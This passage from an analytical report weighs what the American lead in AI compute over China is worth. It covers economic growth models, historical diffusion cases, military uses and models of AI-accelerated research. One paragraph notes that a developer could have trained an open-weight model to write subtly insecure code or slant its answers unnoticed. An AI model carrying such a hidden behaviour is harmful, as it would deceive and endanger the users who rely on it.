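| A Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia | China | The Malaysian operator and Nvidia | The United States |
| An American company runs a Chinese open-weight model at home | The United States | The American cloud company and Nvidia | Nobody in China, once the company has the weights |
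| A Brazilian company runs a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips | Brazil | The data centre's owner and Nvidia | The United States, by refusing new chips |

Open weights bring China influence instead of revenue. Heim expected China's lack of compute to limit its "soft power", because it would have too few chips to serve foreign customers or to export. Open weights partly get around this problem, because foreign companies that download Kimi run it on their own chips. If Moonshot served every foreign user itself, it would have fewer chips left for users in China. Foreign engineers also learn to build on Chinese models, and they find faults and publish improvements that Chinese developers can use.

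A model running on an American server poses a narrower security risk than a chatbot running in China because it need not send anything to its developer. The developer could still have trained it to write subtly insecure code or slant its answers on some subjects, and a user might not notice. Companies that have built their products around one family of models also depend on the next release, which the developer may decide not to publish. The chairs' warning about how long removal would take is most relevant to these companies, which could keep using the old weights for years but would gradually fall behind.

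Washington has more leverage over third countries than Beijing does, because the models those countries download still need chips. Under the November rule, a Brazilian company now needs an American licence to import advanced chips, whichever country's models it wants to run. If Washington refuses too many of these licences, buyers will look for another supplier, but China has few chips to offer them. Huawei's entire output for 2026, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, is less than the compute Chinese companies were renting abroad at the end of 2025.

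## Economic models and historical cases of national advantage

China has about a fifth as much compute as the United States, even counting smuggled and rented chips. This lead makes the United States more powerful only if running more AI raises its output or military strength, which also depend on factories, electricity, skilled people and institutions. Economists have modelled how AI combines with such inputs. Their models describe single economies rather than rival countries, but they can show how much a tenfold lead in AI work would be worth.

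### Compute as labour

Heim's virtual employees have a close counterpart in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could change the world economy. GATE divides all work into tasks and ranks them by how much compute AI needs to learn them. Larger training runs let AI do more of the tasks. Inference compute then determines how many "digital workers" do each one:

digital workers on a task = inference compute assigned to it / compute that one worker needs for it

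GATE assumes that digital workers and people are interchangeable in tasks that AI can do, and that people do the rest alone. This part of the model supports Heim, because doubling inference compute doubles the number of digital workers. GATE also assumes that a digital worker needs more compute when it runs on a weak model, since a smaller model needs more inference to manage a hard task. A follower with worse models would therefore have fewer digital workers than a leader with the same chips.

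But GATE treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose the leader and the follower each have 100 people, and every product takes one day of design and one day of assembly. The table shows how many products each country makes per day.

| Digital workers (follower, leader) | Output if AI can only design | Output if AI can design and assemble |
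|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 55 and 100 | 55 and 100 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 550 |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 100 and 100 | 550 and 5,050 |

If AI can only design, the leader makes 1.8 times as much as the follower in the first row and no more than the follower after that, because more designers don't increase output once everyone has moved to assembly. If AI can do both jobs, the leader's advantage grows from 1.8 times to 5.5 and then 9.2, and it approaches ten as digital workers increasingly outnumber people.

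The example assumes that people can change jobs freely. GATE's users can choose that assumption or assume that nobody changes jobs. With 50 people stuck in design and 50 in assembly, AI that can only design adds nothing in either country.

### How bottlenecks shrink a lead

Bottlenecks limit the gain from faster AI even when AI does most of the work. Suppose a process takes 100 hours, and AI handles steps that take 80 of them. If the AI becomes ten times faster and the other steps don't speed up, the process takes 20 + 80/10 = 28 hours, so it is about 3.6 times as fast.

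A leader with ten times as much AI might run the same steps 100 times faster. It would finish the process in 20.8 hours, 4.8 times as fast as the original but only 1.35 times as fast as the follower. If AI handled 98 of the 100 hours, the leader would be about four times as fast as the follower. A large lead in AI therefore helps most when people do almost none of the work.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the American economy. Their results depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task replaces another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions. Below one, every task is a "weak link" that can hold back total output. If AI could do certain tasks in unlimited quantities, and those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, then

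new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited cognitive labour, which they assume makes up half of all labour and a third of GDP. It would raise output by 14 percent if σ is 0.25, 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and 238 percent if σ is 0.75.

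Their preferred value is 0.3, which implies that even an infinite supply of cognitive AI would make a country only about 19 percent richer. If that is right, cognitive AI can never put the leader more than about 19 percent ahead of an otherwise equal follower.

This is probably too pessimistic about AI, since the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. The people whose work AI took over would look for other jobs. If they were as productive there as the people already doing those jobs, the gain would be about 78 percent (1.5 × 1.19). The true figure should lie in between, depending on how many displaced workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician.

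The history of computing supports pessimism about AI's effect on economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870.

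Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened. Most growth came from using machines for more kinds of work. If the same is true of AI, a country gains more by introducing it into new jobs than by running more of it in jobs where it is already used. But the estimate depends on how quickly tasks became automated, and Jones and Tonetti got those rates by asking ChatGPT. They report that if the true rate was half as high, the measured advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

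The paper also simulates future growth. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as land, would become the bottleneck first.

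### If AI can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work. He calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or delivering goods. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, compute and people simply add up:

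output ≈ A × (compute + the compute it would take to replace all human workers)

Here A is the output per unit of compute, and the formula leaves out supplementary work that only people do. As compute grows, the human term becomes negligible, and output grows at the same rate as compute. A country with ten times the compute would then have nearly ten times the output. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the result follows from his assumptions.

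Those assumptions give the country with more chips a smaller advantage than they seem to. For physical work, Restrepo redefines compute as a bundle of energy and computing resources that control machines, so a country with ten times as many chips but fewer robots and less electricity has less than ten times as much of that bundle.

Natural resources could also reduce the advantage. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) add a fixed supply of an input such as minerals to their model of automation, and assume it receives a tenth of all income. Even if machines can do every task, a country with ten times as many machines and workers but the same minerals produces only 10^0.9, or about 7.9, times as much.

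Korinek and Suh also explain why compute could be extremely valuable for a while. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, there are too few chips to do them all, so a chip's owner can charge as much for its work as the workers it replaces did. The high returns lead companies to build more compute until its return falls to that of ordinary machinery, which they warn may take a long time. It should take even longer in a country that cannot buy the chips it wants, so the follower would still be paying scarcity prices after the leader's shortage had ended.

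The value of a tenfold lead in AI ranges from almost nothing to nearly ten times the output, depending mainly on whether AI can do physical work and work that people now insist on having other people do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. If so, a lead in compute would be worth less in the next few years, when the American lead is safest, than later, when it may be smaller.

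### Ding's argument from history

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies earlier technologies and argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, most widely through its economy. This takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Many other accounts attribute a country's rise to dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits.

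Ding uses three cases. In the first industrial revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery for many trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy, which he attributes largely to its wide use of machine tools and its supply of mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American companies made wider use of computers, and Japan's economy never caught up with America's.

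Three cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from other differences between these countries. The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of land and minerals, and Japan suffered a banking crisis. Still, the cases are good evidence against assuming that whoever invents a technology gains the most from it.

Ding's theory can support Heim's argument. If use matters more than invention, a follower that copies a model has copied the less important part and still needs chips to use it. But the theory also gives skills and institutions a larger role than the supply of machines. A hospital with disorganised records, or a ministry where nobody may change a procedure, will not use much more AI just because chips become plentiful. The leader's extra compute would then sit idle or do work of little value.

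AI may differ from earlier technologies because it can supply some of the skills its own adoption requires. A coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, whereas an electric motor could not rewire a factory. This would make compute more important than Ding's cases suggest. Compute would help less where the obstacle to adoption is a manager's reluctance or a legal rule.

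Slow diffusion is a bigger problem for the compute argument. Electricity took about fifty years to transform American factories and cities after Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric light in the 1870s. The American lead in AI chips looks fairly safe only until about 2028. If AI spread as slowly as electricity did, China could have plenty of chips before most American companies had learned to use theirs. The lead is worth much more if AI spreads in five or ten years.

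### China's strategy

China's government has made diffusion its main goal for AI. *China's AI Strategy* (Balavadze, 2026) reports that the government wants AI to be as ubiquitous as electricity by 2030 and to have built an "intelligent society" by 2035. In testimony published by Brookings, Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander has similarly described China's plan as staying close behind on models and trying to win on applications.

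According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption, cheap models that are good enough, and AI in physical products. JPMorganChase judges that the United States is still ahead overall, but that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

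The growth models suggest how China could get more out of each chip. If AI makes design and planning cheap, the scarce inputs are factories, robots and power. Suppose that AI in the earlier example can only design. The follower has 200 people and 200 digital workers, and the leader has 100 people and 1,000 digital workers. The follower makes 200 products a day and the leader makes 100, even though the leader has five times as much AI.

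China does have more of several of these inputs. It accounts for about 52 percent of the world's annual installations of industrial robots, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). JPMorganChase's figures show how different the two countries' strengths are:

| | United States | China | Larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment by companies, 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion | United States, 5 times |
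| Electricity generated, 2025 | 4,670 TWh | 10,707 TWh | China, 2.3 times |
| Growth in yearly electricity generation since 2019 | 221 TWh | over 2,500 TWh | China, more than 11 times |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The electricity can power factories and robots, even though China has too few AI chips to need much of it for data centres.

Chan adds that Chinese robot makers can draw on suppliers that already make batteries, sensors and motors for electric cars and phones. Unitree, one of these robot makers, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. Chan still considers Waymo and Tesla, both American, the leaders in self-driving technology, and he describes the models that American companies build for robots as the best in their class. But he doubts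 that those companies can scale up production as well as Chinese ones.

To match the United States, China would have to get much more value out of each chip. If the American lead in compute is 5 to 1 and the value of AI work is proportional to compute, China would need to get five times as much value as the United States would from the same number of chips. If returns diminish and value grows with the square root of compute, China would need 2.2 times as much. The second target is plausible in industries where China has far more factories, but nobody has measured whether China reaches it in any industry.

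For now, the mix of industries may favour the United States, because AI is better at office work than at physical work. Suppose AI could do tasks worth a third of one economy and a fifth of another. Unlimited AI would then raise output by 50 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second, according to Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.5. An economy with more services would gain more at first, and one with more manufacturing would catch up only when robots became capable enough. JPMorganChase leaves open which kind of economy will benefit more.

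State support does not remove every obstacle to adoption. JPMorganChase reports that two Chinese rulings bar companies from laying off employees because of AI. Such rules protect workers, but they also slow the movement of people into jobs that AI can't do, and GATE's gains depend on that movement. The Chinese government also insists that AI systems be ideologically reliable, and it could change its policy abruptly. In the United States, public opposition is a more likely obstacle, since Americans report less enthusiasm about AI in surveys than people elsewhere do.

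CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries are moving in different directions, but argues that contrasting an inventive America with a China that spreads technology hides harder questions, such as how well each country can spread it. Ding himself has argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. A government target for AI use is therefore poor evidence that companies will use AI well.

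### What adoption requires

China's AI apps have 499 million monthly users, more than a third of the population, but those users average only about six minutes a day. American AI companies' higher revenue suggests that their customers use AI for more valuable work, but neither usage nor revenue measures how much AI has raised output. JPMorganChase finds that the productivity gains needed to justify American AI investment have not yet appeared in national statistics.

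A country can reach this kind of adoption with few chips, but deeper adoption takes many more. *AI Sovereignty* points out that training creates a model's abilities, but they are useful only through inference. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI was about 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025 would supply about 42 million digital workers, even with none set aside for training. Shared among 499 million people, that would give each person about 40 minutes of a digital worker's time per eight-hour working day.

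The figure of 15 is very uncertain, and models have become more efficient since, so the result could easily be several hours or a few minutes. But at any level of efficiency, the United States could provide about five times as much in total as China. China can pursue wide adoption while most people ask short questions and most factories run small models, but it would reach its compute limit if hundreds of millions of workers delegated a large part of their jobs to agents.

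Robots would need inference too. Even if each of Unitree's 5,000 humanoid robots used as much processing power as an H100, together they would need less than 0.3 percent of the compute inside China, though a million such robots would need more than half. The actual load on data centres should be much smaller, because a robot can do most of its routine control on a modest onboard chip, which is easier to make than a data-centre chip. This is one reason to expect China's compute shortage to hurt its industrial uses of AI less than its office work.

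Chan concedes that the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". His case for China depends on AI remaining a tool that makes other industries more productive. If AI becomes able to do nearly all work, China's factories would still be valuable, but every additional chip to run them would be valuable too.

### Military use

According to JPMorganChase, AI has not yet visibly shifted the military balance between the great powers. Armed forces use it mainly for intelligence, logistics and decision support, where small improvements can add up. These uses differ greatly in how much compute they need.

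A drone that has to recognise a target or navigate without a radio link needs a small model on board, because an enemy can jam its connection to a data centre. The number of such drones a country can build depends on factories and cheap chips. JPMorganChase counts drones and critical minerals among the supply chains that China controls, so China should be strong in this area whatever happens to its supply of data-centre chips.

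Sifting through intelligence takes more inference, though the amount varies widely. Suppose an agency records and transcribes 10 million hours of speech a day. At 150 words a minute, that is about 120 billion tokens, or 0.6 percent of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI could generate in a day in 2025, so either country could process all of it. Continuous video from satellites and drones would take far more compute, as would having agents investigate every suspicious item. More inference also helps in searching an opponent's software for flaws, though the cybersecurity tests suggest that one country can attack many individual targets with little compute.

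Jones warns that weak links may delay AI's economic benefits but speed up its dangers, because breaking a single link can do great damage. An attacker can disable a payment system without having a larger economy or more AI workers than the victim. A follower with a capable model and a modest reserve of chips could therefore do serious harm, even if it fell further behind in output every year.

A state can also reserve compute for its priorities. If China reserved a tenth of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory for its armed forces, they would have 180,000, enough for about 2.7 million digital workers at Epoch AI's rate. That is more than one for each of its roughly 2 million active soldiers. Companies and researchers could then do a tenth less AI work inside the country.

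The United States could match that reserve with 1.25 percent of its own compute, which would give the two armed forces equal capacity. If it set aside a tenth instead, its armed forces would have eight times as much as China's. A reserve therefore protects the follower's ability to do threshold tasks, such as planning a supply route. It does not protect the follower's position in a contest where each side keeps adding compute to outdo the other, because the leader can add more at a lower cost to its economy.

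In a sudden crisis, the compute that each military has already secured may matter more than the national total. Commanders can make little immediate use of commercial chips that lack access to classified data or that nobody has tested with military software. China could gain from preparing earlier, especially if the American government had to negotiate with private companies for capacity. In a long war, the United States would have time to move commercial chips to military work, as long as its data centres and their power supply survived.

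## Whether more instances speed up AI research

A leader can also use its extra instances for AI research. If they improve its models faster than the follower can improve its own or copy the leader's, the leader will have better AI workers as well as more of them. This is the strongest version of the compute argument, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the economy finding a use for ten times as much AI.

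### The feedback loop

A developer that uses AI for research needs compute both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. The researchers study results, propose changes and write code. In an experiment, they train one model with a proposed change and another without it, then compare the two. The developer builds successful changes into its next model or uses them to reduce the compute its current model needs. The same chips can then run better researchers, or more of them, and the process repeats.

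Anthropic argues in its *2028* paper that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead. It reasons that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so more compute leads to more discoveries, and that AI systems doing research will speed up this process.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a common way to model this:

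AI researchers = C × A

rate of improvement in A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β)

C is the compute that runs the researchers, A is the number of researchers that each unit of compute can support, and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work when many researchers are active at once. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, growth keeps speeding up even when the developer adds no chips. Two countries with equal models have the same A, so one with ten times as much compute as the other improves 10^λ times as fast, or about three times as fast if λ is 0.5.

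These equations have no term for experiments, which is a serious gap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data. The pattern is similar at MiniMax and Zhipu.

*Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, projects that after AI takes over the research, a leading company would still use more of its compute for experiments (35 percent) than for running AI researchers (5 to 10 percent). A follower with the same split could double its number of AI researchers by taking 5 to 10 percent of its compute from other uses, but doubling its experiments would take another 35 percent.

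### What a larger research staff is worth

AI Futures Project considered a scenario in which AI enlarges the pool of researchers a thousandfold, every AI researcher is as productive as the best humans, and the compute for experiments stays the same. It estimated that progress would become only 25 times as fast, because the researchers would lack the compute to test their ideas. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a fivefold speed-up for an earlier stage, when AI can match the best human coders and developers can afford to run many copies. Both forecasts rely heavily on judgement.

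The larger estimate implies a rough value for a tenfold lead. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases in a row, so if each had the same effect, each would multiply the speed of research by the cube root of 25, or about 2.9. A leader with ten times as many AI researchers as the follower, but no extra compute for experiments, would then progress about three times as fast. But the effect is unlikely to be constant. The first tenfold increase over today's human staff should speed up research by more than a factor of three, and a tenfold increase in an already huge AI workforce should speed it up by less.

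AI Futures Project also writes that if China had two to four times as much human talent as the United States, the advantage would be barely noticeable on this scale. That seems too dismissive, because by the same arithmetic, four times the talent would make research about 1.9 times as fast.

A country with ten times the compute can also run more experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by an AI safety organisation, suggests this formula:

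speed of research = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for each exponent, as long as they add up to one. The table applies the formula to a tenfold lead.

| The leader has ten times as much | Speed of research relative to the follower | With the other plausible exponents |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour only | 3.5 times | 2 to 5 times |
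| Experiment compute only | 2.8 times | 2 to 5 times |
| Both | 10 times | 10 times |

The last row is an upper bound because the formula treats more labour as the same staff working faster, and Redwood Research points out that adding staff helps much less. Ten copies of a researcher will sometimes have the same idea, and none can start the next step until someone finishes the current one. Still, a country that can increase both inputs should gain considerably more than the threefold estimate.

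### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Researchers who are short of compute can design their experiments more carefully, or test ideas on small models first. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far such work can make up for a lack of compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so if labour and compute can easily replace each other, developers should have bought far more compute per employee.

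Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, meaning researchers can replace compute fairly easily. But the leading models grew so quickly that an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero. In that case, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would not improve the algorithms.

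The data, only 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year suggests OpenAI used several times more compute on research than on its final training runs. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the results if it stayed constant, but if it changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

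If the second model is right, the leader's advantage depends on the size of the models it trains. If the leader has ten times as much research compute and both countries train models of the same size, the leader can run ten times as many full-scale experiments. If it instead trains models ten times as large, it can run only as many full-scale experiments as the follower, though it learns about larger models from them.

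### What developers have measured

The best measurements of how much AI speeds up research come from the companies doing the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain.

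Redwood Research guesses that AI was helping Anthropic's staff about as much as if they had all worked 1.55 times as fast. By its formula, research on algorithms would then be about 1.27 times as fast. It attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress would be about 1.18 times as fast. Even if the employees' estimate of four times were right, overall progress would be only 1.75 times as fast.

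AI is far better at some parts of research than at others. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the tokens its research agents write. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

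The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI had also acquired much more compute, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

Better evidence of compute scarcity comes from that month, when OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers used about 85 percent of the freed chips for other models. They evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. We don't know how valuable those experiments were, but reusing the chips this way is what we would expect if compute limits research.

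It is less clear whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days counting only from 2023. Developers were also rapidly increasing their training compute, which explains part of the growth. Todd concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it is too early to tell. Mythos looked like a jump, but it was a single model, and the jump may have come from an increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain.

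### Models of a self-sustaining acceleration

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or human researchers. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work each chip can do. Both have to improve quickly for the acceleration to continue. If only efficiency improves, people still do the remaining tasks at their old speed, which holds up the research. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

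Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07. A ratio above one means that doubling the research done so far more than doubles what each chip can do, which is enough to sustain the acceleration. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45.

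The acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability because the data are too poor. Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends mostly on the efficiency ratio, and published estimates of that ratio range from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models.

The same model can estimate how a tenfold lead in AI researchers affects research capacity. Suppose both countries have the same number of human researchers, the follower's AI researchers can do as much work as its human ones, and the leader has ten times as many AI researchers as the follower. At Tadepalli's preferred value for how easily tasks replace each other, the leader's research capacity is 2.1 times the follower's if AI can do half of all research tasks, and 5.5 times if it can do nine-tenths. The advantage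 from extra instances grows as AI can do more of the research, even if the ratio of chips stays the same.

But Tadepalli leaves out experiments, and including them could change the result completely. Whitfill and Wu show that if extra researchers can't easily substitute for experiments, research with fixed compute will not keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. Economists are still divided over how serious this obstacle is. METR (2026) summarises a paper by nine economists, including two METR researchers, that examines several possible limits, such as data, training compute, inference compute and experiments. The economists do not find overwhelming evidence for any of these limits, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

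If AI research accelerated, the same delay would leave the follower further behind. If the efficiency of AI doubles every six months, a leader with a six-month head start has AI that is twice as efficient as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as efficient. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that this could lead to a winner-take-all outcome. It also identifies a limit, which is the time needed to design, train and test each new model. If that takes three months, a leader with a six-month head start is only two rounds ahead, however fast its researchers think.

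### How ideas leak

The United States has had several times as much compute as China for years, yet DeepSeek estimated internally that the best American models were only about three to six months ahead in October 2026. A simple calculation suggests that the lead would be longer if the two countries learned nothing from each other. In the equation that Tadepalli and others use, the level of technology depends on all the research done so far. Suppose research effort triples every year in both countries, and the follower always does a tenth as much research as the leader. The follower then reaches each level about 2.1 years after the leader (log 10 / log 3). If it does a fifth as much, the delay is about 1.5 years.

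In this calculation, the delay stays the same, so a constant compute advantage does not produce a growing lead unless research begins to accelerate itself. The real delay is also much shorter than 1.5 years. Distillation explains part of the difference, and leaked ideas probably explain much of the rest. Research may also depend less on compute than the calculation assumes.

According to AI Futures Project, ideas spread when researchers publish papers, rivals study a new model by talking to it, and companies hire one another's staff. The group thinks this is why all the large developers in both countries are within about a year of each other. These ideas help a follower because so much research compute goes to finding out what works. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 used a tenth of its research and development compute. A rival with a tenth of that compute budget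 could in principle have repeated them if it had known every result in advance.

MiniMax and Zhipu still spend money on experiments, which suggests that no rival learns that much. Epoch AI adds that even a follower that understood a new method the day it came out would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader kept improving. The leader also benefits from leaks.

Automated research could make secrets easier to keep. AI Futures Project expects that many human researchers would quit if they were moved to a guarded military base and had their phones taken away. Automated researchers can't quit or join a competitor, and a company that relies on them can let fewer people see its results. Epoch AI thinks that companies with more compute could soon use their extra automated researchers to widen the gap in model quality, even if the gap in compute stays the same.

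### Putting a country's compute in one project

National totals may also exaggerate the leader's advantage in research, because no American developer controls all of the country's chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15 percent of the world's AI compute and puts two-thirds of it, or 10 percent of the world total, into a single project. The largest American project has 15 to 20 percent. The United States therefore leads by 5 to 1 in national compute, but its largest project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's.

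The American half of this assumption has held up well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned more, but about half of its compute goes to its cloud business, and other products use some of the rest. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both rates continued in 2026, OpenAI's share would reach 13 to 20 percent by the end of the year.

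The assumed Chinese share of 10 percent of the world's AI chips now looks too high. At the end of 2025, that share would have been about 2 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk counted only 1.8 million in China, including smuggled chips. Many companies held these chips, and AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of world compute at barely 1 percent. If China gathered two-thirds of its chips into one project, that project would have about 6 percent of the world total. An American company with 15 to 20 percent would have 2.5 to 3.3 times as much.

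A government project could make up some of this gap by not serving customers. OpenAI was using 44 percent of its compute to run models in October 2025. With the same split, an American company with 15 to 20 percent of world compute would have 8 to 11 percent of world compute left for training and research. A Chinese project that used its entire 6 percent for research would be behind by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.9. If it gathered 10 percent, the two would be about even.

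This would leave companies, hospitals and hundreds of millions of users to share the remaining third of China's chips, along with whatever they could still rent abroad. China would give up much of the wide adoption that its government has made its main goal.

A single project also bets on one set of ideas, much as one large team of AI agents tends to settle on one approach. Several American companies with separate research programmes are more likely to find a method that a single project would miss, and leaks would soon spread the method among them.

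The United States could concentrate its compute too, and the market is already moving that way. SpaceX has rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceX's own xAI models. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows a third faster than the world's during 2026, they will have 20 to 27 percent at the end of the year. A merged American project of that size would have 2 to 2.7 times as much compute as a Chinese project with 10 percent of the world's total, and 3.3 to 4.5 times as much as one with 6 percent.
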